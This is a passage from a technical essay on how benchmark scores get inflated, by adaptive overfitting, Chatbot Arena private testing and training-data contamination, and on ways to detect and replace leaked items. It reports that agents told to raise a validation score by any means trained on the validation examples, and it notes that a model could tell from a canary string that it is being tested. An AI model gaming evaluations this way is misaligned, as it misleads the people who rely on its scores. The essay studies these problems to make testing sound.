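The constants hidden in "of order" are also very large. To answer 100 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 5.5 million items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used looser settings and 10,000 holdout cases, and the program gave a valid estimate of the useless classifier's accuracy. In a second version, where 20 of the attributes carried information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

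### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where it is enough to know the best score so far. The organiser chooses a margin, say 1 point, and updates a team's published score only when a new entry beats it by more than that margin. If the published score is 80%, an entry that scores 80.6% leaves it unchanged. An entry that scores 82.3% raises it to 82%, because the organiser rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. Teams therefore learn almost nothing about the test items from most entries. With a 1-point margin, the published score can improve only about a hundred times, however many entries the team makes.

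They prove that with high probability the published best score stays within an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best. This bound holds for any strategy the team uses, as long as the items are a random sample and the score has a fixed range. The bound does not cover the accuracy of entries that failed to set a record.

The simplest version also assumes that each participant has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has.

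For a typical suite, this guarantee is also too weak to be useful. With 500 items, 27 entries and a margin of 5 points, it allows an error of up to about 47 points at 95% confidence. The Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tried a version that sets its margin from the standard error of the difference between two entries, and their attack produced only a small bias. They also reran 1,785 entries from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, and the rankings barely changed. But little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

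### What happened on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same two collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. If reusing a test typically caused as much overfitting as it can in the worst case, much of their apparent progress should have been false.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets by following the original procedures and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). But improvements on the original test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

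That second finding matters more for judging adaptive overfitting. Suppose an older classifier scores 70% on the original test and a newer one 80%. If the new photographs are simply harder, both might lose 12 points and score 58% and 68%. If years of selection had fitted the newer classifier to the old photographs, it should lose most of its 10-point lead on the new ones. The leads mostly survived, so the more likely explanation is that the new photographs differed from the old ones even though they were collected using the same recipe. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of adaptive overfitting, but it is good evidence that small choices in how a test is collected can greatly affect scores.

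Kaggle competitions allow a more direct comparison because they split the test data in two. Contestants see their scores on one part during the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Both parts came from the same data, so a difference in scores could not be due to a change in the test items, as it could with ImageNet.

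Researchers have offered several explanations for why ordinary use did so little harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are imitating the Ladder without knowing it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes two others. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that competing models make very similar predictions, which reduces the effect of selection just as correlation did for the 27 pharmacy variants. Feldman and colleagues showed that year that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit than true-or-false ones.

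These results are reassuring about large tests that produce a single score, such as the photograph competition, whose public part had 3,600 items. At the same accuracy, the standard error on the pharmacy's 500 items would be 2.7 times as large, and the amount by which luck inflates the top score grows in proportion.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A user types a prompt, receives responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points higher than another beats it about 64% of the time. Users keep supplying new prompts, so a developer can't overfit to a fixed list of items. But a model's score still depends partly on luck in which votes it receives.

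In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants privately and could choose to publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10.

To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both plausible candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

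Arena, which runs the site, replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected statistical noise. That is true, since their confidence intervals overlap, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores still inflates the result. The intervals extend roughly 21 points to either side. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

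The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation does little to settle this, because their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A model with a lead of 11 points wins about 51.6% of the time, which is a small advantage but can matter where many models have nearly equal scores.

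Arena also argues that the bias fades as users cast new votes after the release. This is right, because those votes had no part in choosing the winner. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. But if the 3,000 earlier votes still count, a bias of 11 points would have fallen only to about 6.6 points by the time the label was removed.

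Singh and colleagues also dispute the fairness of Arena's private-testing policy. They call it undisclosed and found no academic laboratory using it, while Arena says that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. The statistical remedy is the same whoever is right. Singh and colleagues ask Arena to limit the number of variants and publish every variant's score, so that readers can judge how much selection lay behind a winning result.

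Private testing does help developers find their best model, as Arena argues in its defense, but the model that voters prefer may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its results improved greatly on a test built from similar prompts, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

### AI agents and benchmarks with many scores

Two studies from 2026 examine how far the earlier reassuring findings apply to current language models. Bertran and colleagues had Claude-based agents do the work of machine-learning researchers on eight datasets. An agent would change a training program, see the new model's score on a validation set and decide what to try next, sometimes several hundred times. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on held-out data, which the agents never saw.

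The agents did just as well when a version of the Ladder limited their feedback to whether each model had beaten the previous best. On the five classification tasks, these models' scores were within 1.9 points of their held-out scores. The useful discoveries seem to have produced gains large enough to detect without exact scores.

Bertran and colleagues then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to raise the score by any means. Some agents began training on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. This is contamination as well as overfitting, and the experiment was designed to encourage it. To detect it, the researchers summarised each strategy in at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a fresh agent without access to the validation data. The fresh agent fell short of the original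 score in all 38 of those cases, but in only 6 of the other 64.

The validation sets in this study held thousands of examples, and the agents worked towards a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines benchmarks that report several scores. If a leaderboard shows separate results for mathematics, law and translation, and users choose how to weight them, a model can be the best under many different weightings. Many more submissions then count as records, and each record reveals something about the test items.

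They prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to track the best scores grows only with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to $\log k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, even if the leaderboard shows only the name of an approximate winner.

They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a rule that sent every prompt to one of two existing models at random. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the promising rules by majority vote. The attack succeeded if the combined rule came first on the reused items but not on held-out items. On HELM Lite, which covers ten kinds of task, it succeeded in 0.8% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score, and in 99.2% when it also revealed task-by-task results for every submission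 that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the two rates were 48.5% and 95.2%.

Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random rules, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often developers run into this problem in normal work. But their result does remove one reason for complacency, because a team that looks at ten scores isn't imitating the Ladder as a team with one score might be.

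### A company's own suite

None of these studies followed a private suite through a product's development, so any estimate of the risk there has to be inferred. In several respects, the conditions are worse than on a public leaderboard. The pharmacy's developers see exact scores for each kind of question after every training run, and nobody limits the number of runs. They also read the failed responses, which they need to do to fix the problems.

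Developers who read a chatbot's failed test items can repair them in two different ways. If the chatbot omits the daily maximum for paracetamol, they might teach it to give the maximum for every medicine, which would help with questions outside the suite. Or they might add a sentence about paracetamol to its instructions. The item passes either way, so the score can't show which repair they made.

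The risk is also lower because successive versions share most of their errors, and because a change that takes a score from 60% to 85% is far too large to be luck. It is greatest late in development, when the team uses scores to choose between several candidates within a point or two of each other. Singh and colleagues describe this as a very common situation for language-model developers.

Some precautions take little effort. The company can record how many variants it tried, so that whoever approves the release can allow for selection. It can follow the Ladder and show developers a new overall score only when it beats the old one by more than a standard error, although they would still need detailed results for debugging. It can also keep a second set of items hidden from the developers and run only the final candidate on it.

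Suppose the final candidate scores 86% on the 500 familiar items and 82% on 500 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the 4-point gap could be due to chance. The company would need a larger hidden set, or similar gaps over several releases, to be confident that it had overfitted to the familiar items. If the developers change the model in response to the hidden score and test again, they start to overfit to the hidden items too, and will eventually need new ones.

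## Test items in training data, and how to detect them

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, lets the model answer those items from memory, so its score overstates how well it handles new questions. Contamination can happen before anyone has run the test and is hard to rule out because outside evaluators rarely see the training data.

### How items get into training data

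The simplest way for test items to enter training data is through copied web pages. Developers gather training text from the web in bulk, copies of a popular benchmark sit on many sites, and filters don't catch them all. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, there word for word, even though the Olmo team filters its data and reports ZebraLogic scores. The team has since corrected the error.

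Solutions and discussions can reveal a test's answers even if nobody copies the test itself. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so the fixes and release notes were online before the benchmark existed. One task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while reasoning about the task, recalled the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

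*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on reworded or translated test items also raises scores. Developers now use models to write training exercises, often by rewriting existing ones. If an existing exercise resembles a test item, rewriting it can produce dozens of versions that share no long phrase with the test item. For this reason, Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed models to have been trained on more such duplicates than Olmo 3 was.

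A private suite can leak through testing. When the pharmacy chain runs its 400 items on a provider's model, the provider receives every prompt. The contract determines whether the provider may store them or train on them. If the chain also uses one of the provider's models as a grader, it sends the pharmacists' answer criteria too.

### Overlap of word sequences

The oldest check counts the sequences of words, called n-grams, that each test item shares with the training data. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. A developer that runs the check before training can delete the matching documents. If training is over, it can compare the model's scores on items with matches ("dirty") and items without them ("clean").

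Such comparisons have produced very different results. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 report found very little effect overall, while the Llama 3 report estimated possible gains of up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. The dirty items may also be easier or harder than the clean ones for other reasons, so the difference in scores doesn't measure contamination alone.

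Only someone with the training data can run this check, and it both misses real cases and raises false alarms. The pharmacy's question "My son is four. How much paracetamol can I give him?" has 11 words, so it can't share a 13-word sequence with the training data. A 50-character rule could catch an exact copy, but not a rewording such as "What dose of paracetamol is safe for a four-year-old?" Conversely, a reading test built on Wikipedia will match any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers never leaked.

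Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much the standard filters miss. They converted about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same task as a test item or supplied what was needed to solve it. They found such matches for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 75.9% of the problems they took from the programming site CodeForces. No single published filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

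The 100% figure for MBPP reflects how ordinary its tasks are as much as it reflects leakage. One task, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same thing with different code. Any large collection of Python will contain something similar. A filter strict enough to remove all such matches would remove much of what a model needs to learn programming.

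### Canary strings in use

Developers can filter out documents that contain a canary string, and anyone who can prompt the model can check for leakage by supplying the first half of the string and seeing whether the model completes it. If the missing half is 16 random hexadecimal digits, there are $16^{16}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possibilities, so the model is very unlikely to complete it correctly by chance.

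Completing the string does not prove that a model saw the test items, because people also quote the string in forum posts that contain no test questions. A model that fails to complete it may have seen the items in copies that left the string out, or may have trained on the marked file once without memorising the string. The Django fix described above carried no marker, because a programmer wrote it for Django and not for a benchmark.

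The string also gives a private suite only limited protection. If the pharmacy puts it at the top of its test file, the provider won't receive it, because the harness sends only the individual questions. The pharmacy could add the string to every prompt, but real parents' questions don't contain one, so a model that had learned what the string means could tell that it was being tested.

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended that test makers password-protect their files and that developers filter strictly for canary strings. Encryption works without every developer's cooperation, because web crawlers cannot read the encrypted items. But it fails once somebody exposes the key, as Chen and colleagues point out.

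### Membership inference from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text from its training data. Membership inference methods use this tendency to guess whether a particular item was in that data. The auditor needs the item and the model's token probabilities, which not every provider reveals.

The simplest statistic is the average log-probability of all the tokens in a passage. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%. Unseen passages also contain many predictable words, but they should contain more surprising ones than passages the model was trained on. LiRA compares the probabilities with those from a reference model, so that text that any model would predict well is not mistaken for memorised text.

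Researchers rate these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The training data was half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers written by a stronger model. They then tested how well the detectors distinguished these questions from the other half. After this stage, the average AUROC was 73% for three simple methods, including Min-K%, and 89% for LiRA.

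The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens the attempts that succeed. They used only clean problems, yet the three simple detection methods fell to an average of 58% and LiRA to 80%. With more reinforcement learning, the simple methods came close to guessing. The contaminated model, however, kept much of its advantage. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 8.8 points higher on average than a model with clean fine-tuning, and after both went through the same clean reinforcement learning, it still led by 5.0 points.

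Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can push a model towards or away from a response. With clipping, the AUROC of the average log-probability method fell by 14 points. When they removed clipping and changed nothing else in the training, the AUROC fell by only 2 points. Many forms of reinforcement learning use clipping, so a developer could hide contamination without meaning to.

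Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to detect. The researchers fine-tuned already strong reasoning models on half of the benchmark questions, with written-out reasoning. One 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all the detectors did little better than chance. The models had also become more confident on the similar questions in the unseen half, which left little difference in confidence between the two halves to detect.

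An AUROC of 58% is too low to tell whether a model saw one particular item, but it could still reveal a leaked test if the auditor had 500 suspect items and 500 that the model had certainly not seen. With sets of that size, chance would rarely move the AUROC more than 4 points from 50%. The unseen items need to match the suspect ones in style and topic, because any difference between the two sets could also change the probabilities the model assigns to them, and 500 such items are hard to find.

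### A preference for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to detect contamination without unseen items. If a benchmark file lists its questions in random order, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign a high probability to that order than to any other, but a model that has read the file several times may have learned the order.

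The basic version of the test joins all the questions into one long text and compares its probability in the published order with its probability after many random shuffles. If none of 100 shuffles is more likely than the published order, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Getting much smaller values this way would take a vast number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues divide the file into blocks, about 50 in their experiments. For block $i$ they calculate

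$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{mean of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

For a model that has not seen the file, $s_i$ should average zero. A t-test checks whether the average over all blocks is significantly above zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets hidden in it, most with about 1,000 items. The method gave p-values below one in ten billion for all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times. It detected none of the three that appeared once. In a follow-up experiment, it became reliable at about four copies of a test set.

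Oren and colleagues then examined four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a science test. They report 38 results, including those for a control model trained only on medical papers, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.0013. The Mistral-7B result only narrowly meets that threshold, and they rightly treat it as borderline.

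*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the same test and reported contamination in every model it checked except the base version of Gemma. The two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a low p-value shows contamination only if the published order was random. If a file groups its questions by subject, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU had this problem. They recommend that test makers shuffle their items before publication and state that they did.

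The method also needs the probability that the model assigns to text the auditor supplies, which many commercial services don't provide. It only finds copies that keep the original order. If the pharmacy's questions leaked one at a time through a provider's logs, or as paraphrases, it would find nothing.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Dated test items can be checked for possible inclusion in training data using only the model's answers. LiveCodeBench collects programming competition problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces and records when each one appeared. Training data that ends in August cannot include a problem that first appeared in October. If a model solves a much larger share of the problems from before August than of those from after, its training data may include the earlier ones.

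*LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that a DeepSeek coding model's scores fell steeply on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, and that GPT-4o's scores fell on problems released after its official cutoff in November. Other models' scores did not change drastically from month to month.

Contamination with LeetCode material is a more likely explanation for GPT-4o's fall than harder problems in those months. The fall occurred mainly on LeetCode, while GPT-4o's results on the other sites stayed fairly smooth, so a general rise in the difficulty of competition problems does not explain it. If LeetCode alone had become harder, the other models should also have done worse on its new problems. However, comparing dates can't show which items leaked or how.

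The comparison also depends on an accurate cutoff date. Developers sometimes add newer text in later stages of training, so some of the "after" problems may have been in the training data. There are also often few problems from after the cutoff, which makes the pass rate on them imprecise. With 50 problems and a pass rate of 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

A dated test becomes less useful as models' training cutoffs move past the dates of its items. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. For a model with a later cutoff, the release has no problems from after the cutoff, so it works like any other fixed benchmark. The method therefore depends on a steady supply of new items.

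### Newly written twins of an old test

If no dated items exist, evaluators can write a second version of the test and keep it out of training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a widely used test of arithmetic word problems. Human writers looked at examples from GSM8K and wrote a new set of problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. A model that has memorised parts of GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

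Comparing GSM8K with GSM1k is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues compared how often people solved the problems in each and how many steps the solutions took. They also showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked which was the new one. People picked correctly in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. With a standard error of about 1.2 points, that is not detectably better than the 20% expected from guessing. But problems that look alike can still differ in difficulty, so the human solve rates are the more relevant check.

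Two of the models Zhang and colleagues tested had similar scores on GSM8K but not on GSM1k. Xwin-Math-7B, a small model tuned for mathematics, scored 52.9% on GSM8K and 42.8% on GSM1k. Llama-2-70B, a larger general model, scored 53.8% and 51.6%.

GSM8K has 1,319 test items. Taking 1,000 for GSM1k, as its name suggests, the standard error of Xwin-Math's gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.529 \times 0.471}{1319} + \frac{0.428 \times 0.572}{1000}} \approx 0.021$$

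or 2.1 points. Its gap of 10.1 points therefore has a 95% interval from about 6 to 14 points, which chance cannot plausibly explain. The gap for Llama-2 is 2.2 points, with an interval from about −2 to 6, so it could be zero.

Xwin-Math's gap alone would not show that the model had memorised anything. The new items might be harder, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test, and then every model would lose points, including those that had never seen GSM8K. The interval cannot rule this out, because it only covers chance variation in which items ended up in each test.

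Comparing Xwin-Math with Llama-2 helps to separate the two explanations. If harder items accounted for all of Xwin-Math's loss, Llama-2 should have lost a similar amount, because the two models had almost the same score on the old test. Xwin-Math lost 7.9 points more than Llama-2, with an interval from about 2 to 14 if the errors are independent. Greater difficulty therefore probably accounts for at most a small part of Xwin-Math's loss, unless the new problems are harder in a way that affects this model in particular.

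The models being compared should have similar scores. A slight rise in difficulty that lowers a score of 50% by 5 points might lower a score of 98% by less than half a point. The strongest models could therefore show small gaps because their scores are near the maximum, even if they had trained on as many of the test items as the others.

A twin can also miss contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a set of 250 long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries. The copies came with reasoning from a stronger model. Accuracy on that half rose from 66.0% to 87.9%, but accuracy on the other half rose almost as much, to 87.3%. The model had apparently learned how to solve this type of puzzle. A twin written in the same style would have shown hardly any gap, so an evaluator would have taken 87% as a measure of general reasoning.

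They call this shallow generalisation, and suggest that evaluators detect it by also reporting results on a different test of the same skill. When they used detective stories as the different test, the model's accuracy stayed at about 28%. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because guessing would give about 24% and the stories may have been too hard. When they trained on reworded MBPP problems instead, accuracy on a second programming test rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of the benefit was real programming skill.

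### What models could recite from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit used the more direct method of prompting models to recite the test. For each of the 500 tasks, GPT-5 received the description, the correct fix and the hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to get this information out of another model, changing its approach after each response. It questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much each response revealed that GPT-5 had not supplied, and a further check screened for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away.

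All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned wording from the task's description and the exact fix with its line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in a change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

GPT-5.2's example shows why the hints matter. Its prompt included part of the description, which said a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. Any good programmer could guess from this that the fix checks for a missing username. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which is in the real fix but was not mentioned in the hint.

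This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. We can't tell how much of their scores came from it, because OpenAI published only selected examples and no count of affected tasks. Recitation also doesn't reliably show whether exposure helped, since a model can recite a fix it would have worked out anyway, or benefit from one it saw but can no longer recite. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are better evidence that exposure affected its score, because their descriptions leave out what the tests require.

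OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete fix word for word. However, OpenAI later judged about 30% of the test's tasks to be broken, which is a separate problem.

### Whether contamination survives later training

A model may forget a test item because it trains on far more text afterwards. How much it forgets depends on the size of the model, the number of copies of the item in the training data and the amount of later training. Bordt and colleagues measured the effects of all three by adding benchmark questions to the training data of small models. They express the amount of training as a multiple of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

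A little contamination had a large effect at the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49.2% on questions it had not seen, 64.8% on questions that appeared four times in its training data, and 96.1% on questions that appeared 144 times.

But modern developers train for much longer. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of data, showed no detectable benefit from questions it had seen 12 times. Bordt and colleagues also put questions into one early stretch of training and followed them with five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. The effect disappeared even for questions repeated 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found similar forgetting, except that 144 repetitions still had a statistically significant effect, which the researchers suspect came from differences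 between the groups of questions.

Results were similar for a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B. Bordt and colleagues put benchmark questions into its later training four times, and its accuracy on them rose by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

These experiments stop at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued through post-training, the stages that turn such a model into a product. They gave four small models 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with five copies of GSM8K and MBPP added near the start. By the end of the extra pretraining, the contaminated models were barely ahead of clean ones. After both kinds received the same clean post-training, the advantage returned. It was more than 2 points in nearly all cases and reached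 4 points in one.

Each of these gaps is small compared with the variation expected by chance. On GSM8K, the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and Kocyigit and Yildirim did not repeat the training to see how much results vary between runs. The evidence comes from the pattern across models and tests. If that pattern holds, a developer who checks only the pretrained model could wrongly conclude that the contamination is gone.

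The effect of contamination also depended on the type of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of their advantage was a real improvement. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that fine-tuning on separate practice questions improved results on a mathematics test when the pretraining data contained fewer than ten copies of it, but could worsen them when contamination was heavier.

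The risk is greatest when items enter late in training, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because little clean text follows. Rewritten exercises often enter at this stage. Spiesberger and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of puzzles from half of MuSR. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models did after clean training. About 4 in 10,000 examples matched any given puzzle. The researchers based this rate on what they had found for MBPP in Olmo 3's data, because they found no reworded MuSR puzzles there. The experiment therefore shows how such a rate could affect scores, but not whether MuSR scores have been affected.

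### Published safety prompts

Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. A model that has seen the items of a test for dangerous knowledge scores higher and looks more dangerous, so the developer may take unnecessary precautions. Contamination of a refusal test, which checks whether a model declines harmful requests, makes the model look safer and can lead the developer to release a harmful product.

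Training on test items is harder to call improper when the items are harmful prompts. A developer that knows of a published list of such prompts has good reason to train its model to refuse them, since anyone can copy the list and try it. Nobody would want the developer to leave them out just to keep the test clean. After that training, however, the list is useful only as a regression test, and no longer gives a fair estimate of how the model would treat other requests with the same purpose.

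The wording of published prompts makes the problem worse. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that openly alarming words and phrases are far more common in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, than in real misuse. A model could do very well on such prompts by learning to refuse requests that contain alarming words, and still comply when someone asks for the same help in ordinary language.

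Evaluators can look for test items in training data with a twin test, which compares results on published prompts and new ones written to match. In an invented example, a pharmacy has 400 published prompts that ask for help with misusing medicines, and its specialists privately write 400 more with the same aims in the language of ordinary customers. Its chatbot complies with 2 of the published prompts (0.5%) and 24 of the new ones (6%), a gap of 5.5 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 3 to 8. In a case like this, a suite that used only the published prompts could understate the failure rate by a factor of twelve.

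As with arithmetic, the new prompts may just be harder. A request in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and some of the 24 responses might be reasonable answers to a customer who meant no harm. The specialists should therefore agree, before they see any responses, that each new prompt calls for a refusal as clearly as the old ones do. They can also test whether the chatbot is reacting to wording by adding harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a parent asking which medicines to lock away because they could kill a toddler. If the chatbot refuses those questions but complies with harmful requests in mild language, it is reacting more to the words than to the purpose of the request.

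Overlap checks give little help here. They could confirm that the developer trained on the published prompts, which it may freely admit, but they could not show how far the resulting caution extends. Holding back half of a published collection is not enough either, because both halves share a style that a model can learn from one of them, just as Olmo 3 learned to solve MuSR's puzzles. The new prompts need to come from different writers or from real use, and they will need replacing once developers have trained on them too.

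## Replacing test items: schedules, triggers and hidden reserves

The owner of a test suite needs new items when old ones leak, go out of date or become too easy. Replacements can come from recently published material, from templates or models that generate items, from people who try to write items that current models fail, or from a hidden reserve. Some owners replace items on a schedule, while others wait until measurements show that an item is no longer useful.

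### New items on a fixed schedule

*LiveBench*, a general test of language models, takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. The plan is to add and update questions every month. A program grades each response against a fixed answer, so the test needs no human or model judge. *LiveBench* publishes all its questions, so each batch is fresh only until developers train new models on it.

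The main drawback of scheduled replacement is that the work never ends. If the pharmacy chain replaces all 400 of its items over a year, at an even pace, it needs about 33 new ones each month. At 90 minutes to write and check each item, that takes the pharmacists about 50 hours a month. New items have also had less scrutiny than old ones, and a schedule replaces items regardless of quality, so a good item is removed on the same day as a worn one.

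If no one adds new items, a test that relies on item dates turns into an ordinary public benchmark, as each old release of LiveCodeBench eventually does. Before relying on a "live" test, users should compare the date of its newest items with the training cutoffs of the models they want to judge.

The method also works best where answers are clearly right or wrong. Mathematicians write new competition problems with solutions every year, but nobody publishes a yearly set of dangerous requests with agreed answers on how a chatbot should respond.

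### Items from templates and from models

A program can write test items from a template. The pharmacy could use a question with blanks for a child's weight and the name of a medicine, and a formula that calculates the right dose. Thirty weights, four medicines and five wordings give 600 items for little more work than checking the formula, and the program can draw a new selection for every release.

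But all 600 items test nearly the same skill. A model that learns the calculation will pass them all, including those it has never seen, just as Olmo 3 learned to solve a whole type of puzzle from half of the examples. An error in the formula would also make the answer key wrong for every item that uses it.

Models can write more varied items. In *SafetyQuizzer*, Shi, Jing and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write safety questions in Chinese and had it look up recent events to include. The models they tested refused these questions much less often than questions from other benchmarks, but gave harmful responses at about the same rate.

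A model that writes test items may also give some models an unfair advantage or disadvantage, for example by favouring its own style. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, suggest comparing any model that might have benefited with models that had no part in writing the items. If that model has an unfair advantage, the test maker should drop the generated items.

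### Items that people write to defeat current models

Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, was a web platform for collecting items that current models got wrong. A participant typed an example and immediately saw how a model responded. If the model seemed to be wrong, other people checked the participant's answer. Researchers could then train a better model on the collected examples and start another round, in which participants looked for items that the new model got wrong.

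Finding questions that a model fails takes more work as models improve. If a pharmacy's chatbot passes 90% of the questions a pharmacist thinks of, she needs to try ten on average to find one failure. If it passes 99%, she needs to try a hundred.

The items also depend on which model the writers were trying to make fail. Suppose a pharmacy collects 200 questions that model A fails. Model A scores zero on them by construction, but model B might score 50% even if it is no better overall, because it has different weaknesses. The pharmacy can use the set to find and fix A's faults, but can't use it to choose between the two models. For that, it would need to collect questions against several models, or exclude the model it used for collecting from the comparison.

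### A hidden reserve

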